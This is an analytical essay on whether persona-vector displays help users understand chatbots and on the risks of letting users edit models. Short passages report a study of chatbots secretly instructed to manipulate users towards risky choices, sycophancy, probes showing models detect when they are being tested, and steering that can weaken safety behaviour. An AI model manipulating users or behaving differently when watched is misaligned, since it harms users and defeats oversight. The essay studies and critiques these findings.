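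### Reading the dial

The researchers graded participants against the same scores that the displays showed. Before the second chat, people with a display filled in their ratings with the chart beside the form. The displays had their largest effect on error at this point (d = −0.49), but Karny and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check that people could read the chart. After the chat, the form appeared next to the display panel, so people could probably still consult the display.

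The researchers reply that participants had to do more than read off a number, because judging the entire conversation meant combining information from many turns. That's true, but participants could have combined what the display showed without paying any attention to the chatbot. Someone who glances at a thermometer all day can report the average temperature without learning what makes the room warm. If the researchers had replaced "empathetic" and "sycophantic" with made-up words, people with the changing display could still have lowered their error by remembering roughly where the wedges had been.

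A display might also teach people how the rating scale is used. Suppose a participant thinks the assistant is very respectful and would normally rate it 9. She sees a respectfulness score of 40% on the chart and writes 4 instead. Her error falls, although she may expect the same replies as before.

One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. This person looked at the changing display but preferred to judge by the text, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38, so the rating counted as a serious error in the study. Karny and colleagues say the replies read as supportive on the surface. The score may have detected indifference that the words concealed, or it may have been wrong about this chatbot.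 The study has no third measure that could settle the question, and the participant seems to have got the kind advice they wanted.

The other participant asked the assistant nine questions, on topics from national politics to retirement savings, and watched which ones moved the display. This person had expected an empathetic chatbot (+0.4) but finally rated it −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46, and did better than about nine in ten of the people with the same display. But the empathy vector contrasts understanding replies with factual ones, and a question about retirement savings calls for facts, so a considerate answer might score as "unempathetic". If the home buyer asks about variable rates and the chatbot gives her figures, she could see the same reading and wrongly conclude that it has turned cold.

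### An estimate as the yardstick

These studies measure people's errors as distances from a score that is itself an estimate of the model's state. To test the scores in *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues had a language model write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that these levels accounted for.

| Trait | R² |
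|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

About two-thirds of the variation in the hallucination score therefore came from something other than the level requested. Yet "hallucinatory" was one of only four traits that participants did not significantly misjudge. Because the score is such a weak measure, whether participants agreed with it is little evidence of whether their beliefs were accurate. The researchers suggest that hallucination is too complex to elicit consistently. It may also matter that the vector comes from replies in which the chatbot was told to make things up, which chatbots usually do without being told.

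Comparing people's ratings with measured scores is difficult even for traits with a high R², because the two use different scales. Someone who rates her chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy isn't claiming that it reaches 80% of the score of the most empathetic prompt a language model could write. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. They also found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Their participants correctly judged which chatbots had more of a trait but misjudged how much, and a mismatch between the scales would produce the same pattern.

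The multi-turn study's scores did much better, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. Three people, one of them an author, also checked a tenth of the system prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point out of ten on average. But they didn't rate the chatbot's replies. The test shows that the scores track the traits the chatbot was told to have, but not that its replies had those traits to the same degree, or that the scores would detect a trait nobody had asked for.

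That gap matters most for sycophancy, since nobody told the home buyer's chatbot to agree with her. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The small increase could mean that the assistant barely became more sycophantic, or that the score missed most of the change.

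There is better evidence that persona vectors correspond to something the model uses. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, along an altruism vector while it decided how much of $100 to give away. Its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering along personality vectors changed a model's scores on a personality questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength, with one exception.

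But Sun and Zhang also found reasons to doubt the labels. Pushing the model away from altruism had weak and erratic effects, and a strong push made it more generous in two games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not lie on the same line as altruism. The MIT displays put "honest" and "sycophantic" at opposite ends of a line, so a chatbot that scores low on sycophancy appears as honest, whether or not its answers are true. Xuan and colleagues found that people read too much even into accurate explanations, and users could easily do the same with the label "honest".

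A vector may also capture how a trait sounds more than how the model acts. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness, another language model rated its replies as more forgiving, but it made less forgiving choices in several games. For example, it described sending a small sum as a careful way to rebuild confidence. This shouldn't be too surprising, because their vectors, like the MIT ones, come from replies that a language model had judged to express the trait.

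### Whether the replies would have been enough

The same sunburst could show a second model's ratings of the chatbot's replies instead of readings from its activations. That would work for commercial chatbots whose internals outsiders can't see. Neither MIT study included such a display, so neither shows that the benefit came from the activations themselves.

Karny and colleagues left it out deliberately. They argue that rating the text measures only what is in it, and that a user's bias can influence a model without this showing in its reply. In the home buyer's conversation, for example, "yes, a variable rate usually works out cheaper" reads the same whether the model based that answer on facts about mortgages or on her opinion.

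Some studies have found more information in a model's activations than in its answers. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined whether 11 models could tell when someone was testing them. For one model with a billion parameters, a probe scored 0.873, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's own answers were right only 50.8% of the time. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 64 models that grade other models' work. On test cases designed to fool the models, a probe on their activations agreed with human graders more often than their stated verdicts did. That advantage largely disappeared when the models graded against a rubric.

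The value of seeing a model's internal states therefore depends on the task, and nobody has established it for the sycophancy score in the multi-turn study. That score comes from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a user's wrong opinion overturned the model's answer at around layers 16 to 19. A reading at layer 11 might pick up an early sign of this change, but it probably can't record the change itself.

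Warnings attached to a chatbot's text can also have a large effect on people's beliefs, even when they show nothing from inside the network. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half saw tags under its manipulative replies, and could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted and the tactic explained. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no warnings.

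These beliefs were about the subject under discussion, such as money, not about the chatbot. The comparison group also got no warning, so the general notice that the chatbot could be manipulative may explain much of the effect. The tool took its labels from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which named the tactic it would use. When Smith and colleagues tried a language model that saw only the text, it hardly agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. An output-driven display might therefore be easy to understand but hard to make accurate.

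People may not need much help recognizing blatant sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32). Ratings like these could provide the independent measure that the MIT studies lacked. To be useful, a display would have to help people with subtler cases, such as the home buyer's, where agreement looks like ordinary good advice.

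### Four readings of the same results

For someone who thinks explaining means closing the belief gap, the multi-turn study is the most encouraging, because people's ratings moved closer to the scores. But closer ratings show understanding only if the scores are accurate and there are enough questions to distinguish understanding from memorising a figure. The study asked six questions, and the chart displayed the answers to all of them.

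Someone who thinks an explanation should describe the true mechanism would prefer a reading of real activations to the chatbot's own account of itself, but the reading still leaves out nearly every causal step. A user who sees an empathy score of −0.4 can't tell what in the conversation produced it or how it will affect the reply. Karny and colleagues also checked their vectors against written instructions rather than by steering, so we don't know whether the chatbots used those vectors when they answered.

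If an explanation is an answer a person can use, the results so far are disappointing. *Neural Transparency* came closest to measuring decisions, and people with the chart revised their prompts no more than people without it. The multi-turn study gave its participants no decision to make. By this standard, the warnings that Smith and colleagues tested were crude but have a better claim to be explanations, because they protected people's judgement about the subject they were asking about.

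The participant who asked nine questions and watched the display swing did what the fourth view recommends, and the success of the changing display also fits that view. But the changing display may have succeeded just because its readings were current. The static chart went out of date as soon as the conversation moved on. With fresh readings and no chance to experiment, the people who had it might have done as well as those with the changing display.

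An experiment that separated these possibilities would need several groups, all talking to the same chatbot for the same length of time:

| Group | What people get |
|---|---|
| No display | The chat alone |
| Activations | A changing chart of persona scores |
| Replies | An identical chart, driven by ratings of the chatbot's text |
| Sham | An identical chart, with scores from somebody else's conversation |
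| Watchers | A recording of another person's session with the activation chart |

The researchers would then take the charts away and show everyone new messages, including one from a user who wrongly claims that variable rates always work out cheaper. Participants would predict what the chatbot will do, and the researchers would test those predictions by running it many times. Participants would also decide which of its answers to act on and which to check with a broker.

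If the activation group predicted no better than the sham group, the improvement in the multi-turn study was probably dial-reading. If the activation and reply groups did equally well, either display would meet the standard of the belief-gap view, and a company would have little reason to show its model's internal states for this purpose. The mechanism view would gain the most support if the activation group did better specifically in cases where the text gives no hint of what is going on. If people who chose their own messages predicted better than watchers who saw the same readings, that would support learning by questioning. If predictions improved but people went on accepting the same wrong answers, the display would count as a success under the belief-gap view and a failure under the usefulness view.

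The experiment would show what non-experts gain from the activations, but no result would force anyone to give up their definition of an explanation. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the model's mechanisms could still say that the reply-driven chart had helped people without explaining anything. The experiment would not be hard to set up, because Karny and colleagues have published their code and already use a second language model to rate replies when they build their vectors.

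## What goes wrong when users' edits are not checked

Alice believes that every email containing the word "invoice" is spam. Her filter treats the word as only weak evidence of spam, so it often surprises her. She could learn how the filter uses the word, or she could raise the word's weight until the filter catches every such email. Either way, she will predict the filter perfectly. But if she changes the filter, it will also discard legitimate emails that contain the word, such as a bill from her electrician.

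In this invented version of her case, a fifth of the emails containing "invoice" really are spam:

| | Alice expects the filter to catch | It catches | Really spam | Belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100% | 30% | 20% | 70 points |
| After she corrects her belief | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| After she edits the filter | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0 |

The belief gap can close because the user's beliefs change or because the model does. The gap doesn't depend on the share of emails that are actually spam, so agreement between a user and a model she has edited is no evidence that either is right. CoExplain's editors were in much the same position as Alice, because they predicted the outputs of an AI built from their own rules.

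If Yang and colleagues are right that people expect an AI to judge things as they would, a user is often surprised by a model because its output differs from her own judgment about the world. Her edit then makes the model match her judgment without anyone checking which was correct.

Sometimes the user is right. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Researchers suspect that the asthmatic patients in the data did better because they received care earlier. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have denied asthmatic patients that care. A physician on the team knew that the pattern was dangerous, and the team removed it. Like Alice, the team changed the model to fit a belief, but their belief was well founded.

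### How an edit can fail

An edit can fail even when the user's belief is true, because the readout that prompted it may have been wrong. If TalkTuner's panel shows the home buyer a low education level, the probe may have misread the activations, and she would be correcting a guess that the model never made. Even a correct readout can prompt a pointless edit. Huang and colleagues point out that a hiring model can detect a candidate's demographic group without using it in its recommendation. Removing that information might reassure an auditor but leave the recommendation unchanged.

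The edit may also reach only a simpler model that stands in for the real one. Users of LIMEADE and CoExplain correct the simpler model, and software has to translate the correction for the real one. Similarly, when the home buyer tells her chatbot to stop agreeing with her, it replies that it will be more critical from now on, but she won't know whether anything beyond that reply has changed until she makes another mistaken claim.

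Steering does affect the network, but its effects vary from one input to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested whether better training prompts would produce more reliable steering directions. For each dataset and type of prompt, it used 250 examples to find a direction and 500 others to test it. It measured the difference between the model's scores for an answer that showed the intended behaviour and one that didn't. With every type of prompt, the average moved in the intended direction, but between 29% and 43% of individual examples moved the opposite way. This suggests that the problem comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably won't solve it.

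Some of those reversals may have been too small to change the model's answer. Even so, a user who tries a dial on one question learns little about how it will affect the next. From that single example, she will probably assume that the dial works if the reply changes as she hoped, and she may decide that the label is wrong if it changes the other way.

An edit can also change behaviour that the user wasn't thinking about. Huang and colleagues report that steering directions have unintended side effects on unrelated behaviour, and that they work inconsistently on inputs unlike those used to find them. Geometry gives one reason to expect side effects. If d is the direction of the push and u is the direction of some other trait, both of length 1, then a push of strength N changes the other trait's score by

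N × (d · u)

Pushing a model's activations along one trait's direction leaves a second trait unchanged only if the two directions are at right angles. At an angle of 80 degrees, the dot product of the unit vectors, d · u, is about 0.17, so a push of 10 along "expert" also moves the activations 1.7 along the other trait. In a model with thousands of directions, such a push can shift many other traits. Changing activations can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

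Edits to a network's components raise similar worries. Wang, Kale and colleagues say that earlier methods for altering important neurons let users control only a small part of a model's behaviour and were likely to have unknown effects. If an edit permanently changes the parameters, any side effects will also persist in every later conversation.

Finally, a good edit can cause problems if it stays in place after the user no longer needs it. Suppose the home buyer sets her education to the highest level to see whether the mortgage answers become more detailed, and then forgets about it. A week later she asks about her daughter's medicine, and the system, correctly applying her setting, gives a technical answer that leaves out a basic warning.

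### Editing a news profile

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, tested whether people could improve a recommender by editing its record of their interests. Their website, YourNews, built a profile for each news topic from the 100 most important words in the articles a person had read. It showed the profile beside the news, with more important words in larger type. Readers could remove a word with one click, restore it or add their own, and the recommendations changed immediately.

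Ten graduate students in information science researched two subjects, school shootings and food contamination, and collected passages as if preparing reports for a superior. For one subject they could see and edit their profile, and for the other they used a version that made recommendations in the same way but hid the profile. They worked in two sessions, which simulated visits to the site about ten days apart.

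| | Profile hidden | Profile editable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of collected items that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Share of main events covered, school shootings | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The recommendations were also worse with the editable profile, and people who edited more tended to get worse ones. In the school shootings group, one student removed 15 words, and on average only 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant, compared with 94% and 100% for the two students who changed nothing. Removing words appeared to do about four times as much harm as adding them, although that estimate comes from only five people per topic.

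People have more reason to edit a profile that is working badly, so poor recommendations could be a cause of editing as well as a result of it. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because Ahn and colleagues assigned the versions at random, but the study was small and the system is old.

Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier study by Annika Waern, which found that editing helped bad profiles but usually harmed good ones. Readers in that study had to wait for the next batch of news to see what their changes had done. Ahn and colleagues expected that immediate feedback would let people learn from their mistakes, but it didn't. They suggest that the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. The students' ratings fit this explanation. On average, the students were equally confident that each version could find useful information, and they tended to rate their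 overall experience with the editable version higher, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is a problem for the idea that people learn about a model by changing it and watching what happens, because watching helps only if they can recognise an improvement. Alice would eventually notice a missing bill, but a reader could not easily notice an article that never appeared.

The system kept recommending stories the students had already read, and some students may have removed words to get rid of them. But the system couldn't filter out only the repeats, so someone who had read enough about contaminated spinach might remove "spinach" and lose new stories along with the old ones. If the students wanted new information, the edits didn't get it for them, because their reports covered fewer of the main events.

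Control over a search can also help. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could see and change the terms that a search engine added to their query did 15% better. Editing may have worked there because a search has a narrow aim and the searcher can judge the results straight away.

### Improving the visible score

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found that showing users a score can mislead them in another way, even if they no longer have to judge the results themselves. They studied what happens when people improve a model one small change at a time, guided by whatever the screen shows at that moment.

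In the first experiment, 100 people recruited online judged whether each of 56 words would help a program tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They saw the word, some examples of its use, and two scores that supposedly showed how well the program would do with and without it. The researchers had made up the scores so that some contradicted common sense. For "amazing", the scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it. The words' emotional strength influenced people's decisions about three times as much as the scores did.

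The second experiment used real models and 25 people with some training in machine learning. Each model was trained on 400 reviews and scored on another 100. Whenever a participant removed a word, the program retrained the model and updated the score. The researchers held back 2,500 more reviews for a final test. Scores range from 0 to 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

| | Before the edits | After 56 decisions |
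|---|---|---|
| Score on the 100 reviews behind the feedback | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Score on the 2,500 hidden reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The score that participants could see rose and fell as they edited and ended higher on average, but the gain didn't carry over to the hidden reviews. The score on those fell slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the edits did harm. Participants had fitted their models to the quirks of 100 reviews, which is called overfitting. The participants' own training didn't prevent this, and they weighed words and scores in much the same way as the people recruited online.

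Wu and colleagues then simulated such users in 97,200 runs, varying the data, the type of model and the strategy. On average, the edits made no reliable difference. They tended to help when the researchers had only 500 examples to build and tune the model, and to hurt when they had 5,000. This fits the results for EluciDebug and LIMEADE, where users' corrections were most useful when the program had very few examples to learn from. People know things that a small dataset leaves out but a large one usually includes.

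Users' corrections may still help a chatbot that has learned from enormous amounts of text. The chatbot may have learned a great deal about mortgages but have only six short messages from the home buyer. Its information about her is more like the small dataset, so her corrections to it are likely to help more than her opinion on interest rates. This is an analogy and not a finding, because the simulations dealt with words in simple classifiers.

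### Counting the same evidence twice

Users can also repeat a model's own guesses back to it. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) examines programs that show users what the model has learned and then ask for feedback. What users see affects their answers, but the program usually treats those answers as independent evidence.

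For example, a panel might show the home buyer an 80% chance that she is a beginner and ask how likely she thinks it is. She isn't sure what counts as a beginner, so she accepts the figure and answers 80%. In odds, 80% is 4 to 1. A program that treats her answer as new evidence multiplies the two:

4 × 4 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%

The program has become much more certain although nobody has told it anything. The correction that Daee and colleagues propose is to divide the user's odds by the odds she saw:

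new evidence = user's odds / odds shown to her

Here that is 4 / 4 = 1, which leaves the estimate at 80%. If she had answered 90%, or 9 to 1, the new evidence would be 9 / 4 = 2.25. Multiplying the original odds of 4 by 2.25 gives 9 to 1 again, so the program ends up at her 90% without overshooting it.

They tested this on a program that predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in Amazon reviews. It was trained on 500 reviews, with 824 words and phrases as possible predictors. Participants used sliders to say how relevant 70 of these were to the rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the program's own estimates for the other 22. Without any feedback, the average squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Feedback from the 22 people who saw the estimates reduced it to 1.744, and the correction reduced it to 1.705. The correction improved the predictions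 for all 22.

People who saw the program's estimates also gave answers closer to them. For example, the program put the relevance of "heavy" at 0.20. People who saw this figure gave an average of 0.36, and people who didn't gave 0.52. This was one of the largest differences between the two groups, so the typical effect was smaller.

This feedback improved the model even before the correction, unlike the edits in Wu and colleagues' study. The program had fewer reviews than words, so it could learn a lot from people, and nobody was trying to raise a score. The correction assumes that people combine what they know with what they see rationally, which Daee and colleagues admit is unrealistic in general. It also requires a record of what each person saw before answering.

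### What a small check can miss

The next example uses invented numbers. A model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A user notices a pattern in some of the errors and makes an edit that fixes 12 of them. The same edit breaks 30 cases that the model used to get right, so the number of errors is now

100 − 12 + 30 = 118

If she looks again at the 12 cases that bothered her, she will find all 12 fixed. Her edit looks perfect because she is judging it by the cases she made it to fix.

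A random check is better, but it has to be large enough. The edit breaks 3% of cases, so a check of n random cases has a 0.97ⁿ chance of missing every broken one. That chance is about 22% for 50 cases and 1% for 150.

Finding a broken case doesn't settle the matter, because she will probably find some fixed ones too and has to compare the two numbers.

| Cases checked | Fixed, on average | Broken, on average | Chance of seeing none broken | Chance that fixes equal or outnumber breakages |
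|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 0.6 | 1.5 | 22% | 40% |
| 150 at random | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1% | Nearly 20% |

Even if the user checked 150 cases, this harmful edit would look harmless or helpful nearly one time in five, and few people would check that many by hand. If the model can only answer yes or no, a program can make this less work by running the old and new versions on all 1,000 cases and showing the user only those where the answers differ. Here the answers differ in 42 cases, and she would find all 30 breakages by going through them.

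A user checking her edits would still need to know the right answers. Alice can recognise a real invoice, but the home buyer would need a broker to mark 42 answers about mortgages. With a chatbot, an edit will change the wording of almost every reply, so somebody also has to decide which changes matter.

### Checks that people have tried

GAM Changer, the tool that Wang, Kale and colleagues used for the pneumonia model, has more safeguards than most. It works with generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each factor:

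g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here y is the prediction, g converts it to a convenient scale, and each f is a curve that the user can see and reshape. Changing the curve for age does not change the curve for blood pressure, so these models avoid the spillover that makes steering unpredictable. The effects on patients can still be hard to foresee, because reshaping a curve changes the prediction for everyone in the edited range, and those people may share other traits.

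One curve gave patients over 100 about the same risk of dying from pneumonia as patients 30 years younger. The physician worried that doctors might deny these older patients care, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. On a sample of 5,000 patients, the tool showed that the model's accuracy fell by only 0.0004, or two patients. But the edit affected just 28 patients in the sample, and the tool's results for that group showed that the model now wrongly flagged two of them as likely to die. The tool also showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women. The team could not have learned either fact from the overall accuracy alone.

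The team accepted the edit because they thought it safer to overestimate the risk for very old patients than to miss someone who needed care. That is a value judgement, and measuring accuracy could not have settled it. The same is true of the asthma edit, which could well have lowered accuracy on past patients, since asthmatic patients in the data did die less often. Testing on hidden data protects against overfitting, but it does not reveal when a pattern that held in the past would be dangerous to act on.

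GAM Changer also lets users undo any change, keeps a history with the reason for each edit, and makes them review every edit before saving. Seven data scientists tried the tool for about an hour each and liked it very much, but nobody measured whether their edits were good. They disagreed about what to edit. Two thought one pattern in a loan model made sense but changed it anyway, one of them to avoid penalizing people with no debt. Wang, Kale and colleagues say that despite their safeguards, users could still overfit the model, add harmful bias or manipulate its predictions.

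Wu and colleagues recommend giving people an overview of the whole model before inviting them to change it. *Orbit* (2024) describes a tool for designing ranking systems. The tool shows individual examples alongside overall results so that users don't generalise from a single case. But Daee and colleagues point out that once users can adjust a model in response to its results on a set of test cases, those cases have in effect become training data. This applies to any such display, so the final test needs cases that the user has never seen, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

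Previews and undo buttons depend on the user noticing that something is wrong, and YourNews suggests she often won't. Both are still worth having, because they take little effort and catch obvious mistakes. A written record also helps other people. One of the data scientists said that GAM Changer's history would help with the documents his company prepares for auditors. Huang and colleagues propose that a tool for auditing hiring models record the original concern, the change, and other possible explanations for what the auditor saw. A record could also include an expiry date, so the home buyer's setting would lapse unless she renewed it.

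Some educational software takes another approach, called a negotiated learner model. The program keeps an estimate of what a student knows and shows it to her. If she disagrees, it checks her correction before accepting it. It might show her the answers that led to its estimate, or ask her to solve a problem and revise the estimate if she succeeds. This process can correct either the program's estimate or the student's view of what she knows.

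Similarly, if the home buyer changed "beginner" to "expert", a chatbot could ask her what happens to the payments on a variable-rate mortgage when interest rates rise. Her answer would show whether she could follow an explanation written for experts. But this works only for traits a question can test, and a chatbot that made her prove her age or gender before accepting a correction would be insulting.

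### The right to correct a profile

There is a strong case for letting people correct a system's profile of them without testing the corrections first. The home buyer knows her age, education and plans better than a probe can infer them. If ChatGPT misidentifies a woman as a man, as it did with Viégas, she shouldn't have to show that correcting it will improve its answers. The existing profile usually hasn't been tested either, so testing only her edits would favour the company's guesses over what she knows about herself.

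The EU's GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. It is less clear how that right applies to a guess about a user that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply. Huang and colleagues argue that tools that work with a model's representations of users should respect rights of access, correction and erasure.

A right to correct a fact doesn't guarantee that the correction will improve the model's answers. Even if the home buyer is right that she has a degree, steering the model towards "college" may make some of its answers worse. She needs to know what the edit does, but she shouldn't have to ask permission to make it. The program could accept the correction, show her how it would have changed two or three recent answers, and let her undo it.

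This is reasonable because she bears most of the consequences. The same goes for the students who edited their news profiles. Their recommendations got worse, but they may have valued control enough to accept that, and no one else was affected. They could only make that choice properly if they knew the recommendations had got worse.

An edit to the pneumonia model is different because a physician makes it and patients live with the result. Wang, Kale and colleagues also edited a model that predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis, and they expected a large hospital to adapt it. An edit to a model like that should require a test on hidden cases, separate results for the groups it affects most, and approval from someone other than the editor. Patients should also have a say in how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

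It can be hard to tell which edits affect only the user who makes them. A loan applicant has a right to correct a mistake in his own recorded income, but if he invents a higher income, the lender bears the risk. A 13-year-old who sets his age to "adult" affects mainly himself, but the settings he avoids may exist to protect him. And if a company trains its next model on users' corrections, edits that people made for themselves will affect the answers everyone else gets.

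The man whose lender counts his postcode against him has the opposite problem. The rule affects him and his neighbours, and only the lender can change it. Letting him rewrite the model himself would be unwise, since he has an interest in the outcome and can't see the other applicants. But he could have a right to propose the edit, which an independent body would then test on cases that neither he nor the lender had chosen.
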